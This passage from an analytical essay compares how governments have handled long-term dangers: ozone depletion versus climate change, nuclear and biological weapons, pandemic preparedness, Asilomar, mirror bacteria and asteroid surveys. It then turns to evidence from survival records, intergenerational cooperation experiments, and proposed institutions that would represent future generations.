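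Copying Montreal's trade ban would be difficult. Almost every product takes energy to make, so a country that refused to trade with non-members in anything made with fossil fuels would harm itself enormously, and few would believe the threat. Barrett therefore proposed separate agreements for individual gases and industries, each with its own means of enforcement. Kyoto covered several gases and most industries together so that countries could choose the cheapest cuts, but this made the whole agreement depend on its weakest means of enforcement. The European Union has since moved some way towards Barrett's idea, with a carbon charge on imports of a few goods such as steel and cement.

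Nearly every country joined the 2015 Paris Agreement because it let each set its own target, with no penalty for missing it. Barrett tested such an arrangement in an experimental game. He concluded that it fails to assure countries that others will do their part, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Without that assurance, even a government that cares about the next century may hold back on cutting emissions.

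### DuPont and Exxon

DuPont came to accept regulation in stages. In 1986 it accepted the case for international limits and told regulators that substitutes could be ready in about five years if there was a market for them. On 4 March 1988, its chairman was still telling US senators that the evidence didn't justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March, a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had declined over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

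The timing suggests that the new evidence mattered, but DuPont also had little to lose from a ban. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and a ban would create customers for more expensive substitutes that it was well placed to make.

Exxon had much more to lose, because oil and gas were its main business. Its scientists studied global warming from the late 1970s. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared the projections that company scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63 and 83 per cent were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming a decade and were about as accurate as those of independent scientists at the time.

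In public, the company emphasised doubt. In a 1997 speech in Beijing, its chief executive, Lee Raymond, claimed that the Earth was cooler than twenty years earlier and said delaying action by two decades would probably make little difference. ExxonMobil denies that it misled the public. Supran and colleagues' comparison can't establish what Raymond believed, but it shows that the company had good long-range forecasts.

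Short-sightedness is a poor explanation for Exxon's conduct. An oil company plans fields that will produce for decades, so its managers have good reason to consider how governments might affect demand for oil in twenty years. Looking further ahead could strengthen their motive to oppose regulation. The problem is again an externality, because the company would bear the cost of leaving oil in the ground while the rest of the world would receive most of the benefit.

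### Where climate change stands now

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares countries' promises with the cuts they need to make in its yearly Emissions Gap Report. According to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), the newest edition projects these levels of warming above pre-industrial temperatures by 2100:

- 2.8°C if current policies continue
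- 2.6°C if countries also fulfil their latest pledges and keep up similar efforts
- 2.1°C if they also meet all their targets for net-zero emissions

The world can no longer avoid passing 1.5°C of warming, the more ambitious of the two Paris goals. In the best path UNEP considers, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century. That would require emissions to fall by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035, but current pledges would cut them by only 11 to 15 per cent. Emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about the same as in 2024.

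International climate negotiations have recently gone badly. At COP30, the UN climate summit in Brazil in November 2025, countries called for at least tripling the money that helps poorer nations adapt to warming. But the Sunday Times' *Agreement on climate finance boost secured at COP30* (2025) reports that they left fossil fuels out of the agreement after resistance from Saudi Arabia and other Arab states. The United States sent no delegation, left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, and stayed away from the next summit too.

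COP31, in the Turkish city of Antalya, ended in November 2026 with no overall agreement, the first such failure since 2009 according to Hindustan Times' *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action*. Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale* explains that the talks work by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. The European Union, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those that rejected a text that did not mention fossil fuels. Sources in the Turkish presidency gave a different account in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, saying that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels and that the European Union then objected to wording on trade. Countries did agree on 36 narrower items.

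Again, impatience explains little of this dispute. Oil in the ground is a large part of Saudi Arabia's long-term wealth, so even a Saudi government that cared deeply about its citizens in 2080 might defend it.

Projected warming has fallen over the past decade. Around the time of the Paris Agreement, most estimates of warming by 2100 under the policies then in place were between 3.5 and 4°C. The fall to 2.8°C is partly due to changes in method. The Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025) reports that new methods accounted for 0.1°C of the drop in UNEP's figure from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2025. But some of the improvement is real, and cheap clean energy is a major reason for it. Electricity from large solar plants costs about 90 per cent less than in 2010, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency, and BloombergNEF, a research company, finds a similar fall in the price of battery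 packs. A UN official quoted in Hindustan Times' *If current policies continue, warming could reach 2.8°C within this century* (2026) said that solar power had grown seven times faster than expected a decade ago.

Each doubling of the world's total solar capacity has lowered the price of panels by about a fifth, so ten doublings would lower it by almost 90 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). German electricity customers paid for many of the early doublings, when panels were still expensive, through subsidies that began in 2000. Chinese manufacturers, with government support, later made panels on a vast scale. Both governments also wanted jobs and exports, but most of the benefit of cheap solar power has gone to other countries and later buyers. Short-sighted governments should be least willing to make this kind of investment.

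### Is climate change an existential risk?

Politicians and campaigners often call climate change existential. It is existential for the Marshall Islands, because rising seas could make the country uninhabitable. It is much more doubtful that climate change could cause human extinction or permanently wreck humanity's prospects.

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change over the next century at about one in 1,000, a hundredth of his estimate for AI. John Halstead, who reviewed the subject at length in 2022, struggled to get his estimate of the extinction risk from climate change's direct effects above one in 100,000. Even very severe warming would leave large parts of the world habitable.

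Luke Kemp and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, argued that such confidence is premature because scientists have studied the worst cases too little. They worried less about heat alone than about famine, war and disease striking together and weakening countries' ability to recover. Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that researchers had already studied extreme scenarios extensively, including some implausible ones, and that overstating the danger does harm too.

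A global catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is easier to imagine than one that kills everyone, especially if warming contributes to a nuclear war. UNEP's main projections usually give a level that warming has about a two-in-three chance of staying below, so warming under current policies could exceed 2.8°C. Climate change is therefore a good test of how societies handle slow, shared dangers, but slow progress on it is weaker evidence of how they would respond to a threat that most experts agreed could kill everyone.

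Ozone depletion could have become very serious too. Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3 per cent a year, and two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. Governments prevented that while the losses were still small.

### Which differences were about time?

| Condition | Ozone depletion | Climate change | Does it concern time horizons? |
|---|---|---|---|
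| Substitutes | Ready for aerosols, and about a decade away for most other uses | Expensive until the 2010s, and still lacking for some industries | Partly, because someone must pay before they become cheap |
| Producers | A small number of chemical companies | Fossil fuels used in almost every industry | No |
| Harm | Skin cancer, including in rich countries, and a hole visible on satellite maps | Spread over centuries, and worst in poor countries | Partly |
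| Acting alone | Worth 65 times its cost to the United States | Mostly benefits other countries | No |
| Staying out of the treaty | Meant losing trade | Cost nothing | No |

Timing mattered somewhat, but it can't explain the difference between the two American decisions. Ozone benefits worth 65 times the cost would still cover it if they arrived 85 years later and were discounted at 5 per cent a year. If Kyoto's benefits came fifty years later on average, lowering the discount rate by four percentage points would make them about seven times as valuable. The American share would then be about $85 billion, still only a quarter of the cost.

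Visible harm probably helped to overcome disbelief in ozone depletion. Voters could see the ozone hole on a map, and most of them knew what skin cancer was. But climate change is now visible too, in heatwaves and floods, and most people in the world say they want their governments to do more about it. Disbelief can't be the main reason emissions remain so high, although it still matters in the United States, where President Trump has called climate change a hoax.

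The best evidence that structure matters more than time is a climate agreement that governments made through the ozone treaty. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFCs as well. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that this will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, which is more than the 0.2°C difference between UNEP's warming projections for current policies and for countries' pledges.

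Cutting HFCs benefits the same future people as cutting carbon dioxide, and the benefits are just as distant. But HFCs are easier to control because few companies make them, substitutes exist, and the ozone treaty already had trade restrictions and a fund. American manufacturers that sold the substitutes lobbied for the Kigali agreement, and in 2022 the Senate approved it by 69 votes to 27. No such coalition has formed to cut carbon dioxide, because doing so threatens the main business of some of the world's largest companies and the income of whole countries.

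## Have dangerous technologies been restrained before they did their worst?

When governments limited CFCs, the chemicals had already begun to thin the ozone layer, but the worst damage was still decades away. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could do most of its harm within months, so people would have to act before the harm began, as they have tried to do several times. We can compare these attempts by asking who saw the danger and how far ahead, who gave something up to reduce it, what they did, and whether it lasted.

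### Nuclear weapons

In June 1945, before the atomic bomb had been used, a committee of scientists who had worked on it, led by the physicist James Franck, warned the US government that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race. The next year the United States offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere. The Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, wanted the Americans to disarm first, and the plan failed. In 1949 a panel of government advisers chaired by Robert Oppenheimer opposed developing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. President Truman went ahead anyway, and both countries had tested one by the end of 1955. Each government feared what its rival would do if it held back itself, as the developers do in models of technological races.

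Later attempts did better. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space. By then, fallout from earlier tests was turning up in children's teeth. The ban ended most of the fallout but didn't slow the arms race, because the superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more of them than before. A complete ban, agreed in 1996, has never taken effect because the United States, China and several other countries haven't ratified it. Even so, North Korea was the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2025.

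Few countries have acquired nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but today only nine do. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Nearly all the countries without nuclear weapons have joined a 1968 treaty in which they promise never to acquire any and agree to inspections. Many gave up little by joining, because they couldn't have built a bomb soon, or because the United States had promised to defend them.

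Kennedy's figure may have been too high from the start, since he was arguing for a test ban at the time. But governments then worked to prevent the future he described, so the gap between 25 and nine is due partly to his error and partly to their success.

Limiting the number of nuclear states doesn't stop the existing ones from using their weapons. In September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that five American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account, the captain ordered his men to prepare the torpedo before another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped calm him. Others who served with the submarines have disputed this account.

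It is hard to say how close such incidents came to war. If Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors might still have waited for more evidence. Suppose there have been ten serious incidents, each with a 5 per cent chance of causing a nuclear war. The chance of avoiding war every time was then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If each had a 1 per cent chance, the figure rises to about 90 per cent. Ten peaceful outcomes were more likely than not in either case, so they are weak evidence about how dangerous each incident was.

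The world's stockpile of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, mainly because the United States and Russia cut their arsenals heavily. Their last nuclear arms-control treaty, New START, allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and provided for inspections. It expired on 5 February 2026. According to *Садитесь, тройка!*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, this left the two countries without arms-control treaties, unwritten understandings or negotiations on new limits for the first time since the 1970s. Some older agreements on avoiding accidental war survive, but they don't limit arsenals. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which is hard to reconcile with Kommersant's claim that there were no unwritten understandings.

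Russia had offered to keep the limits on warheads for another year if the United States did the same. The United States wants China to join any new agreement and refuses to limit its own arsenal while China expands. In September the Kremlin complained that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In October, President Trump said he was willing to discuss disarmament with the Russian and Chinese presidents, but Russia also wants to take British and French weapons into account, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*. Both governments had known for five years when the limits would expire, but they disagreed about which other countries a replacement should cover, which made it harder to negotiate than the original.

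### A ban without inspectors

Biological weapons seemed easier to give up. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, after advisers told him that germs were unreliable on the battlefield and added little to a nuclear arsenal. The weapons were also cheap enough for much poorer countries to copy, so the United States stood to gain if everyone gave them up.

Countries agreed to ban biological weapons in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which took effect in 1975. In *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, Prior (2026) notes that the convention now has 189 members but no independent body to inspect them. In *The Precipice*, Ord reported that it had four staff and a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

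The Soviet Union helped sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly broke it with a programme that employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, deaths that Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a weapons programme but learned its size only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989.

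Ken Alibek, a Biopreparat official who later defected, said that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have corrected that mistake. Negotiators spent more than six years on an inspection system before the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose companies' secrets. The first objection has some merit, because a laboratory can use much of the same equipment to make vaccines and weapons.

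In September 2026 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called for a binding agreement on verification and accused other countries of suspicious biological work abroad, according to Interfax's *Лавров отметил зарубежную военно-биологическую активность под мирными предлогами*. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures must extend to threats that AI makes possible and to threats to agriculture and equipment.

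No government is known to have used biological weapons on a large scale since the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. The convention may have helped, since no country now openly defends having such weapons. But biological weapons are hard to control once released, and a country might avoid using them for that reason alone.

### Pandemics after COVID

Many of the defences against natural pandemics would also work against an engineered one. COVID killed at least 20 million people and cost the world economy more than $10 trillion, according to the Hindustan Times article *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system*. In 2022 the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank estimated that adequate preparation would cost about $31 billion a year worldwide, so the losses from COVID would have paid for more than 300 years of preparation.

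About $10 billion a year of the total had to come from new international funding. The Pandemic Fund, which governments created in 2022 to provide some of it, raised only about $3 billion in its first few years, even though everyone remembered the COVID-19 pandemic.

WHO's members adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but only by postponing its most disputed part, an annex on how countries will share new pathogens, and the vaccines, drugs and tests that companies develop from them. Countries can't begin ratifying the agreement until they adopt the annex. They missed their first deadline, in May 2026. After another round of talks in November, they said they still hoped to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

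Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID virus in January 2020, which helped companies develop vaccines quickly. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) explains that richer countries want to keep such open, rapid sharing. Poorer countries remember waiting for vaccines while rich ones bought several times what they needed, and want a guarantee of supplies before they share anything. One proposal is a closed database whose users would sign contracts with WHO, perhaps promising it some of their products at a reduced price.

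The poorer countries face a commitment problem, because their bargaining power disappears once they upload the data. Negotiators were still discussing basic terms in September 2026, including the meaning of "pathogens with pandemic potential". Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. Taking time is reasonable when negotiating a contract, but a new pandemic could begin before they finish.

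### Scientists who stopped themselves

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment. In 1974 he and ten others publicly asked researchers everywhere to pause certain kinds of experiments.

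About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume. They matched precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment:

- Low-risk work could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory with basic precautions.
- Riskier work needed sealed equipment, filtered air or weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory.
- Scientists should not yet attempt the most dangerous experiments at all.

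In 1976 the US government turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safe. The pause seems to have held, though researchers faced only months of delay and the expense of some equipment. The biotechnology industry barely existed, so few people stood to lose a lot of money. Biological weapons were also left off the agenda at Asilomar. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was setting up Biopreparat, which later used the new techniques to make germs resistant to antibiotics.

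Asilomar shows that scientists can agree to stop research they fear is dangerous, but not that they averted a catastrophe, because the bacteria turned out to be much less dangerous than expected.

More recently, in December 2024, 38 researchers warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, which don't exist yet, without strong evidence that they would be safe. Many biological molecules could come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed components and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse this. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria might not be able to infect it. Some of the researchers had been working towards mirror cells themselves and had abandoned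 that work.

John Glass, a synthetic biologist, says that nearly everyone now agrees it would be a "very, very bad idea", according to Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*. kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* lists some of the responses since the warning:

- The UN secretary-general's scientific advisers said in 2026 that mirror cells could be catastrophic in some scenarios.
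- WHO judged the technology to be at least about a decade away.
- RAND, an American research organisation, published a strategy in July 2026 for preventing anyone anywhere from creating mirror life.
- Scientists and specialists in regulation met in Singapore that September to discuss the problem.

These assessments and proposals cannot stop a laboratory that ignores them. A ban would also need a clear boundary, because individual mirror molecules could make useful drugs that the body breaks down slowly. Scientists want to continue working on these molecules, but some of that work would also bring them closer to building a mirror cell.

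In June 2026, the microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall concluded that making mirror organisms failed their test for acceptable research. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who campaigns against experiments that make viruses more dangerous, objects in *More tedium to call out* that the pair have long supported such experiments. Virologists already had laboratories, grants and results to defend when the controversy over altered flu viruses began in 2011, whereas nobody has yet built a career on mirror bacteria.

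### Looking for asteroids

In July 1994, fragments of a comet struck Jupiter and left dark marks as large as the Earth. That year a committee of the US House of Representatives asked NASA to catalogue, within ten years, all comets and asteroids over a kilometre wide that cross the Earth's orbit, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. NASA set up an office for this in 1998 and aimed to find 90 per cent of these objects.

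Astronomers think there are about 1,000 near-Earth objects of that size. They had found about 90 per cent by 2011, and Physics Today's *NASA will not meet goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids* (2014) put the figure at 95 per cent. The search was also cheap. NASA's whole budget for near-Earth objects was $4 million in 2009, according to SpaceRef's *NASA OIG Report*.

Ord estimates that an asteroid between one and ten kilometres wide hits the Earth in about one century in 6,000. Astronomers had found 95 per cent of these asteroids and none was on course to hit soon, so he put the chance for the next century at one in 120,000. The survey showed that most of the feared danger didn't exist, and it would have given people time to act if an asteroid had been on course to hit.

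Congress did less well with smaller asteroids, which could devastate a region. In 2005 it told NASA to find 90 per cent of objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but provided no money for the search, as Dreier (2019) explains in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*. In 2014 NASA had found about 10 per cent of these objects, and only one full-time employee was overseeing the programme. Twenty years after the order, NASA had found 44 per cent, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch*.

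That telescope, NEO Surveyor, will search from space for the heat of asteroids too dark to see easily from the ground. Its planned cost rose from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and its official launch date moved from 2026 to 2028, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), although NASA still hopes to launch in 2027. In *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model*, Grav, Mainzer and colleagues (2023) expect it to raise the share found to about 76 per cent after five years. NASA will therefore probably miss its 2020 deadline by well over a decade, but it did look for the most dangerous objects first.

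### What made restraint easier?

| Danger | When people recognised it | Main cost of acting | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Before the first bomb | Giving up a weapon that a rival might keep | Few nuclear states, but no limits on the two largest arsenals |
| Biological weapons | Decades before the 1972 ban | Small for countries with nuclear weapons | No known large-scale use, but massive secret cheating |
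| Pandemics | Long before COVID | Billions of dollars a year, and sharing vaccines | Too little money and an unfinished treaty |
| Recombinant DNA | Within about two years of the first experiments | Months of delay | Held until the evidence was reassuring |
| Asteroids over 1 km | Over a decade before the survey | A few million dollars a year | About 95 per cent found |
| Mirror bacteria | A decade or more before anyone could make them | Little, because nobody depends on them yet | Held so far, without a serious test |

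People recognised all six dangers before the worst could happen, so early warning can't explain why some efforts went better than others. How soon a danger might strike can't explain it either, because Congress paid to look for asteroids that might not hit for thousands of years, while governments underfunded defences against a pandemic that could begin next month. The clearest successes were cheap and threatened nobody's power or income. The United States, for example, could search for asteroids alone without giving any rival an advantage.

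States sometimes keep a dangerous technology even when they would lose little by giving it up. The Soviet Union, for example, kept its biological weapons programme because its officials distrusted the Americans and had no way to check on them. Advanced AI has few of the features that made restraint easy in the successful cases, because companies already earn large sums from it and governments want it for military use.

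### What can eighty years of survival show?

Humanity's survival for about 80 years since the invention of nuclear weapons is weak evidence that the danger is small. If the risk of an existential catastrophe had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of surviving that long would still have been 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45 per cent.

| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 80 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 45% |
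| 3% | 9% |
| 5% | 2% |

Eighty years without catastrophe is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5 per cent, but weak evidence against 1 per cent. Suppose someone in 1945 thought the yearly risk was equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. After 80 years of survival, they should still give the higher figure a chance of about one in three (0.45 divided by 0.45 + 0.92). This matters because a 1 per cent yearly risk means a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe over the next century. Humanity would need to survive about 300 years before the chance of lasting that long at 1 per cent a year fell to one in twenty.

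Natural dangers have a much longer record. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use the fact that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years to limit how high the risk of extinction from natural causes could be. If that risk were one in 14,000 a year, our chance of surviving 200,000 years would have been about one in a million. They conclude that the true risk is almost certainly lower, and probably below one in 87,000 a year. These limits don't apply to nuclear war or engineered diseases, which our ancestors didn't face.

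Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that even a long record is misleading, because people can't look back on their own extinction and so underestimate how often such catastrophes happen. In one of their examples, a supervolcano has a 50 per cent chance of erupting in each long period, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving an eruption. In each period:

- there is a 50 per cent chance of no eruption
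- there is a 5 per cent chance of an eruption that humanity survives
- there is a 45 per cent chance that an eruption kills everyone

Survivors should expect to find an eruption in only one of every 11 past periods, when the true rate is 5.5 times higher.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this calculation ignores how unlikely anyone would be to survive so long if eruptions were that frequent. Suppose geologists find one eruption in 11 periods. The chance of surviving one eruption is 10 per cent whatever the eruption rate, so it cancels out when they compare possible rates. The calculation is then the same as for one head in 11 tosses of a coin, and it favours an eruption chance of one in 11 per period over one in two by about 72 to 1. Survivors can therefore estimate the eruption rate directly from the record.

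Thomas also imagines a Martian who would be alive whatever happened on Earth. She would have no reason to distrust the Earth's record, and a human who knows the same facts should reach the same conclusion. Thomas's argument assumes that learning whether you are the human or the Martian gives you no further evidence about volcanoes. That assumption seems right, although philosophers still disagree about what people can infer from their own existence.

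This disagreement matters little for nuclear weapons, because a 1 per cent yearly risk remains possible whoever is right. If Thomas is right, the table above needs no correction, whereas if Ćirković and colleagues are right, survival is even weaker evidence of safety. Most nuclear wars would also leave survivors, so the absence of one since 1945 is ordinary evidence that the yearly chance of war isn't very high.

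Another difficulty is that people forget successful prevention or decide it was unnecessary. Before the year 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing computers that recorded only the last two digits of the year. Few systems failed, and many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. Some of the spending was probably unnecessary, but it is hard to say how much because nearly everyone made at least some repairs.

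The six cases in the table are also a poor basis for calculating a success rate. All are well known because people took unusual precautions or because something went badly wrong. Historians are less likely to notice a dangerous project that a laboratory abandoned, or a hazard that nobody thought to investigate. Someone who chose six other cases, including leaded petrol, asbestos and smallpox eradication, could get a very different rate.

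## Can institutions be built that look further ahead?

Governments dealt with most of these dangers one at a time, often after an alarm. Some reformers want permanent institutions that would make governments consider distant dangers routinely. The right design depends on whether people are unwilling to protect the future or are willing but stopped by the rules. Two experiments help to distinguish between these problems.

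### A pool that passes to strangers

In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) recruited Americans online to play a game in groups of five, each representing a generation. The first group received a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20, for a bonus of up to $1. If the group took no more than 50 units, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, every later group got nothing. Each group had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another.

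A selfish player would take 20 units, because restraint benefits only strangers who arrive later. But 68 per cent of players took no more than their fair share of 10. Even so, only 4 of the 20 first groups preserved the pool, and no fourth group inherited a full pool.

In another 20 games, the players voted by each proposing an amount, and everyone received the median of the five proposals. All 20 pools survived until the games ended.

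Simple arithmetic explains much of the difference. If 68 per cent of people show restraint, the chance that all five members of a group do so is 0.68⁵, or about 15 per cent, and a single greedy member is enough to ruin the pool. Under the median rule only three need to show restraint, and the chance that at least three do is about 81 per cent. Voting also changed what people chose. Among voters, 88 per cent proposed 10 units or fewer, which raises a group's chance of preserving the pool to nearly 99 per cent. Hauser and colleagues think many people will hold back only if others do, which a binding vote guarantees.

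The vote worked only when it bound everyone. In a third version, three members voted while the other two took as much as they liked. If those two took 20 units each, the voters could take no more than 3 each without destroying the pool. In longer games that Hauser and colleagues simulated from players' choices, 84 per cent of pools lasted 15 generations when the vote bound everyone, compared with 1.5 per cent when two members were free to ignore it. They compare the version with two unbound members to the Kyoto Protocol.

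Players in these games knew exactly how much they could safely take. Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, told some groups only that the limit was between 30 and 50 units. Of these groups, 85 per cent preserved the pool with voting and 23 per cent without it. When groups knew that the limit was 40, the figures were 88 and 17 per cent. The study had only 40 pools, and its range of 30 to 50 is much narrower than the range of expert opinion about engineered pandemics.

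In these games, then, the rules were mainly at fault. Voting works as a remedy only if most people are willing to hold back, because a selfish majority would vote to empty the pool. National elections are also much less direct than a vote on how much to take. Balmford and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which players elected representatives to decide for them, and cooperation fell.

### Giving the future a spokesperson

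Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues removed the conflict within each generation to see what groups would choose together. They put 180 Japanese students into groups of three, arranged in chains of five generations. The first group in each chain could share 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. Choosing the larger sum reduced both of the next group's options by 900 yen, while choosing the smaller sum left them unchanged. Each group had ten minutes to talk and decide.

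In some chains, the researchers asked one member of each group to negotiate on behalf of later groups, though that member's own payment still came out of whatever the group took. Groups with a spokesperson chose the sustainable option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for groups without one. The spokespeople also seem to have persuaded others, as 54 per cent of the ordinary members in their groups ended up favouring the sustainable option, about twice the share in groups without one.

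The voting rule would have helped little here, because 72 per cent of the people in groups without a spokesperson wanted the larger sum. The problem was what people preferred, or what they thought about before choosing. But a single sentence of instructions changed many of their choices, so their preferences can't have been very firm.

The evidence is weaker than it might seem from the 180 participants, because there were only 12 chains and groups could see what earlier groups in their chain had chosen, so their decisions weren't independent. Students may also have taken the instruction as a hint about what their professors wanted. A 60 per cent success rate is also poor for a danger that every generation must avoid. If each generation independently has a 60 per cent chance of choosing well, the chance that five in a row will do so is about 8 per cent.

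Researchers have since tried the idea outside the laboratory. Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, asked half the respondents to an online survey in Taiwan to imagine themselves as members of a future generation. This raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax over the existing policy by 11 per cent, though nobody had to pay the tax. The earlier studies they review had mixed results. In Bangladesh, imagined future generations affected the choices of rural people but had little effect on city dwellers. In another study, the technique didn't make people more willing to donate to environmental groups.

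### Four proposals and what they would treat

John and MacAskill, who divide the causes of short-termism into lack of knowledge, lack of motivation and faulty institutions, propose reforms for each.

| Reform | How it would work | Main problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Research institutes inside government | Independent staff report on long-term trends and the likely effects of policies | Missing information, and disbelief that results from it |
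| Futures assemblies | Between 50 and 250 randomly chosen citizens serve for about two years and advise the government | Election incentives and party conflict |
| Posterity impact statements | Legislators publish a bill's long-term effects and a plan to reduce any harm | Missing information, and harm that falls on later people |
| A legislative chamber for the future | A second chamber has to approve every law | Partiality towards people now alive |

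The assemblies would apply Kamijo's idea on a national scale by having ordinary people speak for later generations. No country had created one when John and MacAskill wrote, but Ireland had used a temporary citizens' assembly. It led to the referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion, and it influenced the country's climate plan. This shows that politicians sometimes listen to randomly chosen citizens, although many living voters already cared about abortion.

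Impact statements could merely embarrass a minister who proposes a harmful bill, or they could require legislators to pay an insurance premium equal to the expected damage. For a bill with a 1 per cent chance of causing £10 billion of harm, the premium would be £100 million, which would turn a distant cost into an immediate one. This approach has the same limit as corporate liability, because no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe.

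The chamber for the future is the most radical proposal, and John and MacAskill call it speculative. Citizens chosen by lot would serve in it, perhaps alongside randomly chosen experts. The state would motivate them by setting their pensions decades later, according to how well their decisions had turned out. Members of a later chamber might do the judging, knowing that their own successors would judge them.

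Delayed pensions would reward members for a good school system or a sound energy policy, whose results are visible after thirty years, but would give them a weaker incentive to reduce existential risk. At Ord's average rate of 0.18 per cent a year, the chance that a catastrophe will destroy a pension due in thirty years is about 5 per cent. Members who cut that risk by a tenth would raise the expected value of their pensions by only about half a per cent. The state could instead reward visible steps, such as building vaccine factories, but someone would first have to decide which steps mattered.

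### Advice without power

Several countries have tried something like the first proposal. Finland's parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993, with 17 members drawn from all parties in proportion to their seats. Every four years the government publishes a report on Finland's future and the committee responds. The committee also chooses its own subjects to study and assesses how new technology may affect society, but it has almost no formal power over laws.

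Jones and colleagues count Finland's committee as a success because it has lasted longer than the other bodies they studied and the government has tended to adopt its responses. They think it helps that the members are themselves politicians, who can raise its findings informally with colleagues. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that Finland makes different decisions as a result. A government may accept recommendations it already agreed with, and a committee can last a long time if it doesn't challenge anyone.

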